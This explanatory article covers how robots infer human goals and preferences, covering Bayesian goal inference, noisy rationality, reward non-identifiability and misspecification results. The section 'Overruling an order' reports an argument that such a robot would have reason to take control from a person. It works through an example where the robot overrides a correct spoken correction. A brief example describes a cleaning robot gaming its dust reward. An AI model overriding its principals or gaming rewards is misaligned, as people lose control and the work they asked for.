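# Human-robot interaction and learned representations: how robots interpret people and where they go wrong

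## How a robot turns behaviour into a guess about intention

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that share a space or a task with people, from robot arms that pass tools across a workbench to self-driving cars in traffic. A robot's sensors can measure the position and speed of a person's hand, but not what the person is reaching for or how they would like the job done. The robot therefore has to guess the person's intention from their behaviour and plan its own movements around that guess.

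Robots already plan with a model of physics, and Dragan (2017) argues in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that they also need a model of cognition when they are around people. People react to what a robot does, so treating them as moving obstacles is not enough. If a self-driving car starts to merge, for example, the driver behind it brakes, so the car's own movement changes the behaviour it was predicting.

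### Movement, goal and preference

A robot in a kitchen might try to predict where a person's hand will be in half a second, or work out which cup the person wants. It might also try to learn, over days, that this person wants cups carried slowly and well away from the laptop. The movement is over almost at once, the goal lasts until the person has the cup, and the preference still applies to other cups on other days.

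In their review *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) call the notion of intention "complicated and ill defined" and note that researchers apply it to strategies, choices of object and preferences. They separate inferring goals from predicting physical movement, with a further group for studies of traits such as fatigue or trust in the robot. Many systems combine the two main tasks. One design in the review infers the goal first and passes it to a neural network that generates the path. Another first classifies the motion, for example as reaching or installing, and infers the goal from that.

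Movement, goal and preference are still worth distinguishing, because a robot can be right about one and wrong about another. A hand reaching for a cup follows much the same path, for most of the way, as a hand about to rest on the table beside it. A robot could predict that movement almost perfectly and have the goal wrong throughout. Preferences add a further difficulty because they vary from person to person. Dragan gives the example of driving, where some drivers are aggressive and some are not paying attention. In one of the studies that Dragan summarises, the robot car continually estimated the style of the driver beside it, and improved the estimate by edging towards that driver's lane, because attentive drivers brake and distracted ones carry on.

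### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most models of people in this field borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. Echchahed and Castro (2025) give the standard definitions in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A state, s, is the situation at one moment, such as where the arm, the cup and the person are. An action, a, is what the agent (the robot, or whoever is choosing) does next. The reward, R(s, a), scores the action in that state with a number. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

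An action may bring a reward only later, so the agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the goal is three steps away, and we ignore discounting. If the agent goes straight to the goal after its first step, a first step towards the goal has a Q of −3, and one in the opposite direction has a Q of −5 because the agent has to come back. The difference in Q shows how much the detour lowers the return, and a robot uses this difference to interpret the detour.

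In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the program finds a policy by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring more reward. A robot interpreting a person has the reverse problem, because it sees the actions and must infer the reward that would explain them. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning or, more broadly, reward learning. The main alternative is imitation learning, which copies the person's policy without inferring its purpose. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. Imitation doesn't require a model of how people choose, but it reproduces their mistakes and copes badly when circumstances change. Reward learning tries to capture why a behaviour is desirable and so can carry over to new situations, but it has to assume a model of the person.

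### Representations, listed and learned

Each camera frame contains a huge number of values, few of which matter for the task. The robot predicts and decides from a much shorter summary, called a representation. Formally, a function φ takes the recent observations and returns a short list of numbers, x, and the policy works from x instead of the images. The function takes several observations because one is often not enough. For example, a single image shows where a hand is, but the robot needs a sequence to tell which way it is moving.

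Echchahed and Castro give the example of a simulated car in a busy city. The car's summary of the scene has to include the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the movements of pedestrians, but it can leave out the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees. Keeping too much detail slows learning. If the summary drops something the task depends on, the car can't learn the best policy however long it trains.

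Engineers used to write the summary by hand, as a list of features: distance from the cup to the laptop, tilt of the cup, speed of the arm. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) called this work important but labour-intensive and argued for algorithms that discover useful features from the data. A hand-written list has advantages in robotics. Every number on it has a name, a person can inspect it, and the robot may be able to learn from only a few demonstrations. But nobody writing the list can foresee everything that any user might care about.

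A neural network trained directly on the task doesn't require such foresight, but it has a different problem. Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred papers and conclude that learned representations are prone to spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the right behaviour in training without being the reason for it. If the laptop stood at the left end of the table in every demonstration, the network may have learned to keep right when the person meant "keep away from the laptop". The two behaviours look identical until somebody moves the laptop.

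Features also give the usual recipe for a reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot arm carry cups from a shelf to a table and describe each path by three features: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup stays from the table, and how deep it goes into a zone around the laptop. The score of a path is a weighted sum,

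R(path) = θ₁φ₁(path) + θ₂φ₂(path) + θ₃φ₃(path),

where each φ is a feature and each θ a weight. (They write it as a cost to minimise, which only flips the sign.) The robot takes the features as given and learns the weights. A lasting preference, in this scheme, is a set of weights. Someone who cares only about keeping the cup low has a weight on the table feature and zeros elsewhere.

### The noisily rational model

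To get from actions back to a goal, the robot needs an assumption about how goals produce actions. Perfect rationality will not do, because a single clumsy movement would rule out the true goal for good. The usual compromise is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often. In the form that Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use for a small drone flying around a walking person, the probability of an action given a goal is

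P(action | goal) = exp(β·Q(action; goal)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a; goal)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a that the person could have taken. In the drone's case Q is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that starts with the step in question, so a step off the direct line is possible but less likely.

The number β sets how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1. The better of two actions is exp(β × the difference in their Q values) times as likely to be chosen. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out that doubling every weight in the reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fix the overall size of the weights before comparing values of β.

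The idea came into robotics from psychology, where it was a theory of how people interpret one another's behaviour. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that an observer has a model in which agents tend to act rationally towards their goals, and inverts it to infer the goal from the action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), by the same three researchers, developed the proposal at length. A robot also needs the model to describe how people actually behave, which it may not do well even if it accurately describes how they interpret behaviour.

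The inversion itself is Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior probability for each goal on its list, multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that goal, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal)·P(goal) / Σ P(action | g)·P(g),

with the sum over every goal g on the list. The result becomes the prior for the next action. The same rule serves for preferences, with sets of weights in place of goals.

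### Two cups

A person sits at a table with cup A on one side and cup B on the other, and the robot treats each as equally likely to be the goal. A first movement towards A takes no extra effort if A is the goal and one unit of extra effort if B is, because the person would have to come back. The reverse is true for a first movement towards B.

The hand moves towards A. If A is the goal, the model gives that movement a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), which is 0.73 when β = 1. If B is the goal, the probability is 0.27. The priors are equal and cancel, so belief in A rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 5, the same movement raises it to 99%.

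These two results differ only because the robot assumes a different level of reliability in the person. Each further movement towards A, at the same costs, multiplies the odds by exp(β) again, so at β = 1 belief rises from 73% to 88% to 95%, and it takes five movements to reach the certainty that the robot reaches after one at β = 5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. Setting β too high is riskier than setting it too low. In simulations, a β set too low remained a good choice even when the person acted perfectly, while a β set too high led to poor inference when the person made mistakes.

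When the list of goals is complete, even a rough guess can be useful. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, analysed data from 196 people who cleared a set of tasks on a screen with a virtual robot. One version of the robot replanned only after the person had reached a target, while another used the rule above to infer the target from the person's motion and replanned on the way. The second robot's guess was wrong 27% of the time on average, and up to 41% for some layouts. Teams still finished about half a second sooner with it than with the robot that waited, and participants preferred it. Wrong guesses did slow the teams, since a robot that was given the true goal saved about 0.7 seconds over the one that waited.

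That is encouraging, but the game's conditions favoured the method. Participants chose a target by clicking on it, and the software then animated the movement. Every possible goal was a dot on the screen, and the robot had a list of all the dots. A wrong guess wasted a little time, and the next few movements corrected it.

Now suppose the person at the table wants neither cup. They have lost their balance slightly and are reaching for a clear patch of table beside cup A to steady themselves. The robot applies the same rule and, at β = 5, again gives A a probability of 99%. Bayes' rule divides by the total over the listed goals, so the probabilities of A and B sum to one whatever the person does. The 99% therefore compares A only with B, not with the possibility that the person wants neither. The planner will still use it as the probability that the person wants cup A, and may send an arm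 towards the cup, where the person is about to lean. More data makes this worse, since every further movement towards that patch of table raises the probability of A.

Adding a third entry, "something else", under which both movements are equally likely, helps less than one would hope. If this entry has a prior of 10%, the cups split the rest evenly and β stays at 5, the probability of "something else" is still 10% after one movement towards A and below 3% after three. It falls because steady motion towards one cup fits reaching for that cup better than it fits "something else". The problem is not limited to Bayesian methods, since a neural network that classifies motion into a fixed set of goals normally also has outputs that sum to one.

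### Where error enters

A robot's guess about intention depends on three things that someone had to supply: a representation of the scene, a model of how people choose, and a list of goals. Any one of them can be wrong even when the other two are right.

If the robot at the table tracks the hand as a single moving point, an open palm coming down on the wood and a hand shaped to grip a handle produce the same numbers. The camera image shows the difference, but it is lost in the representation. Bobu, Peng and colleagues define this kind of mismatch precisely, using φ_H for the person's representation of the situation and φ_R for the robot's. Alignment is high when a linear transformation of φ_R comes close to φ_H in every situation, measured by summed squared error, and when φ_R is small, with a penalty for each extra dimension to discourage irrelevant features. This score would be hard to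 compute for a real person, because nobody can read φ_H directly, so it works better as a definition of the target than as a test.

If a robot's reward is based on a representation that leaves out too much, the robot can get a high reward without doing what people wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects gets the most reward by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again.

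The noisy-rationality model fails when people depart from the best action systematically and not just at random. Dragan describes people who take a mug from a robot in whatever grip is most comfortable at that moment, and then have to twist an arm or regrasp to put it on the shelf. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people to measure how such short-sightedness can affect inference. In one grid world, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is out of sight. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much worse than the top one. Across the test environments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality worsened inference by much more than results differed between kinds when the robot had the right model. Because the people were simulated, the study shows how large the damage can be but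 not how often real people cause it.

β does not cover some other departures. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) notes that the Boltzmann model computes the value of every state in advance, so it allows for slips in single actions but not for a mistaken plan. People may also act differently because they know the robot is watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) studies games in which the person knows the goal and the robot has to infer it. When two actions serve the task equally well, a robot using standard inference learns nothing from the choice between them, but a person who expects the robot to interpret that choice can use it as a signal.

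In the case of the steadying hand, the list of goals failed. Fisac and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person walking across a room swerves around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model. In shared autonomy, where a robot adjusts a person's joystick commands, a missing goal means that the robot helps with the wrong thing. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) is motivated by this problem. A robot can estimate β as it operates and treat a low value as a warning that no listed goal fits. People still write most of these lists by hand. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) leaves two problems to future work: replacing hand-specified sets of candidate policies, and handling a person who changes goal halfway through.

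A robot can have trouble telling these errors apart. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, observe that when a person's input fits nothing in the robot's representation, the robot may be missing a feature or the person may just have given a clumsy demonstration, and a few observations are not enough to tell which. A richer representation does not solve this, because it makes it easier for a wrong hypothesis to fit the input.

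### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs establish what a robot could learn about a person's reward even from unlimited observations of their behaviour, provided the proofs' assumptions hold. Learning experiments in which the researchers know the true features show which ones a robot learns and which substitutes it uses instead. Robots can practise with simulated partners for far longer than volunteers would tolerate, and later tests with people show how much of the skill carries over. In laboratory trials, researchers can pair a robot with a person whose aim is not on its list and measure whether it detects the gap. They can also compare a robot's predictions with recordings of human movement, although the people recorded cannot react to the robot. Tests of pretrained models check whether networks trained on very large collections of images and text interpret people and instructions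 correctly. Studies with participants measure how people work with a robot and what they think of it, but their reliability depends on the number of participants and the quality of the questionnaires. Accident investigations and recalls document failures in ordinary use, but they cannot show how often robots misread people without causing harm.

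## What behaviour can and cannot reveal: mathematical results

The robot at the table had seen only a few movements of one hand, and its list of goals was too short. Suppose instead that it has watched the person for long enough to predict what they will do in any situation, and that it considers every possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this robot cannot work out what the person wants unless it assumes something about how the person makes decisions.

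### One behaviour, many rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner covers everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, including skill, habit and bias. The robot observes only π, so any planner and reward that together produce π fit its observations.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

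That planner looks like a cheat, but less artificial ones work too. Suppose the person at the table can reach for cup A, reach for cup B or keep still, and always reaches for A. Four accounts fit:

| What the person wants | Reward for A, B, keeping still | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Cup A most, then cup B | 1, 0.5, 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| To avoid cup A most, then cup B | −1, −0.5, 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
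| Nothing in particular | 0, 0, 0 | Reaches by habit, for A if it is there and otherwise for B |
| Cup B | 0, 1, 0 | Mixes up the cups when both are there |

Watching more reaches won't help the robot tell these four accounts apart. Each assigns probability 1 to a reach for A, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number, and the robot's beliefs are unchanged even after a thousand reaches. Changing the situation doesn't help either. If we take cup A away, all four accounts predict a reach for B. If the person had kept still instead, we could have changed the last column of each row to fit.

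The accounts imply different actions for a robot meant to help. On the first, it should pass the person cup A, and on the second it should move cup A out of reach. If only these two accounts are possible, giving the person cup A has a loss of 0 on the first and 1 on the second, giving them no cup has the reverse, and the compromise of giving them cup B has a loss of 0.5 on both. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. This is because the robot's losses under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy for R.

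Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, does not change what a person prefers. Sometimes several different rewards explain what a rational person does in one environment, and watching the person in other environments can show which is correct. That method fails here because the robot does not know how rational the person is.

### Why simplicity does not help

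The usual advice to take the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well does not help us tell a reward from its opposite, even though the second account in the table looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them (their Kolmogorov complexity). Adding two minus signs turns a program for someone who pursues R into one for someone who has the reward −R but pursues its opposite, so the lengths barely differ.

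Simplicity also favours some useless explanations. Any program for a compatible planner and reward can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra instructions turn the policy into a complete explanation. One such explanation sets every reward to zero and has the planner follow π regardless, which implies that the person wants nothing. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that the person never errs. If people twist an arm to get a mug onto a shelf, a robot that accepted the second explanation would conclude that they wanted to twist it.

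These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short to write, since one could always invent a language that favours the right answer. Choosing the simplest program still does not identify the right answer when simplicity is measured by running time as well as length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are rational. The argument seems plausible to me as a description, but the robot's problem does not depend on it, because the result about R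 and −R already leaves the robot unable to tell whether to pass the cup or remove it.

### What the remedy concedes

Armstrong and Mindermann address this by adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observation. People rely on such assumptions constantly. Two onlookers often agree about what a third person wants, and since the theorem applies to them too, they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching. The noisily rational model is one such assumption, because it fixes the planner and leaves only the reward to infer.

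Assuming a specific planner removes much of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if people really are noisily rational, all the rewards that fit their behaviour rank policies in the same order in the environment where the robot learned. They find no such guarantee for new environments. This is a problem because the main reason to learn a reward instead of imitating people is that the reward should carry over to new situations.

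Behaviour alone cannot test the assumption that a person is noisily rational. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is noisily rational for some reward. If the reward is unrestricted, the model can therefore fit almost any behaviour perfectly, including that of someone who is not noisily rational.

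Evidence about how a person decides would help identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and calls. She may want to win the money and be judging by her cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell which reward she had, provided they knew what each part of the procedure represented. This is much harder to know for a brain than for a labelled program.

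### When a small error stays small

In practice a robot will assume some planner, and the assumption may be roughly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether the inferred reward is then roughly right too, and prove one theorem in support of each answer. Their robot picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log-ratio between the true and the assumed probability of each action and is zero when the two agree.

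The negative result applies to continuous actions, such as the position of a hand. For any model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation. The squared error in θ for that person is still more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring high numbers if θ is high and low ones if θ is low. The person is noisily rational, except that when θ is almost 0, they greatly overvalue a narrow range of numbers next to 1. The robot records a 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0. We can make the range as narrow as we like, which keeps the divergence tiny.

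A real person is unlikely to be like this. The quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions that the robot happened to record, and if it covers a narrow enough range of actions, the person would hardly ever choose one of them. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial for these reasons.

Their good news is a bound. If θ* is the true value and θ̂ the robot's estimate, then on average over datasets

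E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between person and model),

where the divergence counts only the situations that the person actually visits. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward's error. The bound requires a unique best-fitting reward and a property called strong log-concavity: plotted against θ, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards by at least c everywhere. Roughly, an action that loses its appeal as θ rises must never regain it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues also give a simple exception, a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, and not in between.

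A linear bound can also be loose. When a person has mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to actions, the bound on the divergence contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 at the discount factor γ = 0.98 used in the paper's gridworlds.

The experiments are more encouraging than that figure. In gridworlds and a moon-landing game, the reward error shrank steadily as the robot's model approached the simulated person's behaviour. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A network trained to imitate these players stood in for the true human policy. The robot's model moved towards it in steps from near-perfect play, and the reward error fell without sudden jumps. This evidence comes from real mistakes, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad,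 and models of people will not necessarily improve by blending in the right answer, as this one did.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives exact conditions under which a robot can learn an adequate reward from a wrong model of the person. If the reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one, the noisily rational model works for any person who gives every action some chance and whose most likely actions, in every situation, are exactly the optimal ones. How often the person makes mistakes, and which ones, doesn't matter. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any error.

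A wrong β is harmless here because the theorem assumes that the robot knows the whole policy. With unlimited data, the error only rescales the reward. When the robot has only three observations, β determines how strongly it draws a conclusion from them, which is why an overconfident β did so much damage in the earlier case with a few hand movements.

Requiring exactly the same ranking is strict, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow approximate answers. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A robot whose model of a person is wrong, for example because it ignores a bias, will infer the person's reward with an error below ε if and only if the person always behaves as the model would predict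 for someone whose reward lies within ε of theirs.

Some small errors fail this test badly. If the discount factor the robot assumes differs at all from the person's, there are rewards for which the error is at least 0.5, and Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal. The failure can be shown by assigning every state s a number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an endless path, the discounted extras sum to −Φ(start) whichever route the person takes, so they don't affect the person's decisions. A robot that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore cannot tell whether such extras are part of the reward. But if the person's γ is 0.98, the extras don't cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) remains at every step. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the original reward. A slightly wrong model of how actions change the world causes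 a similar failure.

Small changes in the policy itself can have the same effect. At β = 1, someone who prefers cup A by 0.01 reaches for it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers cup B by 0.01 reaches for A 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. This mistake would matter little to the person, whose preference was weak, but the distance does not depend on the size of a reward, so the mistake counts as a complete reversal.

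Hong and colleagues' bound also covers a wrong discount factor, with an error that shrinks as the mismatch does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative results because the two papers allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, which excludes the interchangeable rewards on which the negative results depend. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical. They also object that distance between parameters is a poor measure, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but recommend opposite behaviour. They accept, however, that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set of rewards. A robot that learns three weights on three named features has such a set, and may avoid the problem if that set contains the person's true reward.

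### Short-sighted people

A systematic bias can break the condition about most likely actions by making the wrong action the most likely one. *Human irrationality* measures the effect in simulation. In one set of small random problems, the robot had 64 candidate rewards and was scored on the probability it gave the true one. The robot could score worse by treating a biased person as noisily rational than by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior.

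Surprisingly, when the robot had the right model of a person's bias, it could learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In the random problems, this happened at one or more settings for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested.

A short-sighted person can reveal more about what they want than a far-sighted one, as an example with a walker on a five-by-five grid of ice shows. Two cells hold rewards, a hole carries a penalty of 10, and the walker slips sideways on one step in five. The far reward is worth 4, and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A far-sighted walker goes round the hole to the far reward in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about the near one. A walker who plans just five steps ahead goes for the near reward only if it is worth 1, so a robot that correctly models the short sight can infer its value. A robot that assumes noisy rationality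 draws the wrong conclusion from the same walk.

Random error can be informative in the same way. A perfectly rational person always picks the better cup, whether it is better by 1 or by 2. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2, so the frequency shows how strongly they prefer it.

The effect was large in a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards. The robot learned almost nothing from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, and still gave the true reward about a 25% chance. With a driver who planned three steps ahead, the probability rose to about 50%, because this driver left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough and otherwise merged normally.

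The robot has to know about a bias to use it in this way. Rough knowledge may be enough, because in many cases a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. But each simulated person had a single bias, and real people have several at once.

### Options the person did not have

The noisily rational formula divides by a sum over everything the person could have done, so the robot also needs to know what their options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller one. The shopper saw only one option and would have bought it whatever they preferred, so the robot should learn nothing from the purchase. A robot that assumes they saw both packets concludes that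 they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues used gridworlds with lava to simulate robots with a wrong list of the person's options. The worst mistakes occurred when the person lacked the best option and the robot's list also omitted some options they did have. The person's choice could then be the worst item on the robot's list. In one example, the person took the less bad of two poor routes. The other routes on the robot's list were all shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava. The average loss in such cases was 2.06, against 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one.

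Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss from these mistakes is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and if each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. Under those conditions, every harmful error is offset by an equally likely one that helps by the same amount. There is no obvious reason to expect real errors to balance in this way.

One suggestion is to give the robot a long list of options. If the list includes everything the person considered, and the person considered at least two options of unequal value, then it includes something worse than what the person chose, so the robot cannot mistake the choice for the worst option available. This guarantee does not cover the shopper, who considered only one packet.

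### People who teach and people who do not

A person who knows that a robot is learning may act to inform it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares literal people, who simply pursue their goal, with pedagogic people, who choose actions that teach. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass and thinks the odds are even. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot sees someone take the pavement and assumes they are literal, the chance that grass is allowed falls to one in three. If it assumes they are pedagogic, the chance falls to zero, and if they were in fact literal, the robot has ruled out something that may be true.

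Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general whenever person and robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. The proof has three steps:

- U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
- U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the pedagogic person adapts their behaviour to a literal robot and does at least as well as before.
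- U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

A robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. This holds if the robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it assumes, and if people who try to teach a literal robot do not make things worse.

Milli and Dragan checked the ranking on existing data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a penalty. As predicted, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot, which contradicts the first step of the ranking. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they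 teach, and that this harms the pedagogic robot's performance more. Estimating each person's level of teaching did not help. They also showed that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can worsen the robot's inferences about the reward.

### Overruling an order

An order is also behaviour, and a robot that treats it as evidence about what the person wants may decide not to follow it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an argument by Milli and colleagues (2017) that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences should not obey blindly. They add that such a robot would have a reason to take control away from the person, because it could always achieve more of the person's reward than the person would. But they also cite the same work for the danger that a robot with a wrong model of the reward can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

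The two cups show how this could happen. After three movements towards cup A at β = 1, the robot's belief that the person wants A is 95%. The person then says "not that one", which the robot treats as another noisy choice, as reliable as a movement. Its belief in A drops only to 88%, so it still passes cup A. This is probably right if the person wanted one of the cups. But if they were steadying themselves on the table, the robot has overruled a correct order because its list of possible aims did not include theirs.

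### How often the bad cases occur

None of these theorems shows how often failures occur. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a model fails if it goes wrong for a single pair of rewards, even if it works for almost all others. They also show how to relax this definition. If a set of rewards contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and the robot picks its answer from that set, then a guarantee proved for the set holds at least 95% of the time. That probability has to come from data about people.

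How often errors occur in the simulations depends on how the researchers generated the cases. In Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds, the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, but a few mistakes were severe, with the largest loss almost 25. However, the researchers drew most of the option lists at random, and shoppers do not overlook packets at random. The landing game and the coloured tiles involved real people, and the researchers could count the robot's errors because they had set the reward themselves. In a kitchen, nobody can look up the true reward, so any count of the robot's errors would depend on assumptions about how people choose.

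## Experiments on which features a robot learns from people

In a learning experiment, the researchers decide what the teacher cares about, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, and compare it with the feature the robot learns. These experiments test whether the robot acquires the right description of the situation, which theorems about reward inference usually take for granted.

### What counts as an aligned representation

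Bobu, Peng and colleagues set four criteria for a representation. It should contain everything the person cares about, so that some reward built on it matches theirs. It should leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task. The robot should be able to learn it without demanding much time or effort from the person, and people should be able to understand it. Their alignment score, written out, covers the first three:

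ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

Here o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of the same situation, F is the matrix that translates φ_R into φ_H, and λ is the penalty for each extra dimension. The fourth criterion has no separate term because a robot with a good translation can show the person examples labelled in the person's terms.

The translation F has to be linear because the robot would need a huge number of labelled examples from the person to learn a complicated function. If F could be any function, raw images would lose nothing, since a camera image usually contains enough information to work out how far the cup is from the laptop. Suppose the person cares about the cup's height and its horizontal distance from the laptop. A robot that records the cup's three coordinates already has the height, but no weighted sum of coordinates equals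 the distance, so its error is large. A robot that records the height and the distance has no error and needs only two numbers.

One weakness of the score is that its penalty depends on how many numbers the robot records, regardless of whether they matter. If the second robot also records how far left the cup is, the best F ignores this third number, so the score falls only by λ. But a reward learned from a few demonstrations may depend on it.

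*What Matters to You?* (2023) defines alignment by similarity instead, so the same videos should be similar in the robot's representation and the person's. This definition is easier to test because people can answer questions about similarity. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out that alignment is a matter of degree under any definition.

Few studies have measured which features a robot learns from people. In one comparison that Bobu, Peng and colleagues review, features that a person had taught separately produced a third as much alignment error as raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

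### Teaching one feature at a time

A robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), if the robot's confidence estimate suggests that no feature on its list explains the push, the robot asks the person to teach it only the missing feature. The person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance is comfortable. This movement is called a feature trace. The person gives several traces, in different directions and from different heights.

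A trace supplies an order, since the feature should be stronger in each state than in the states after it. A neural network φ turns a state into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to make the observed orders probable under

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

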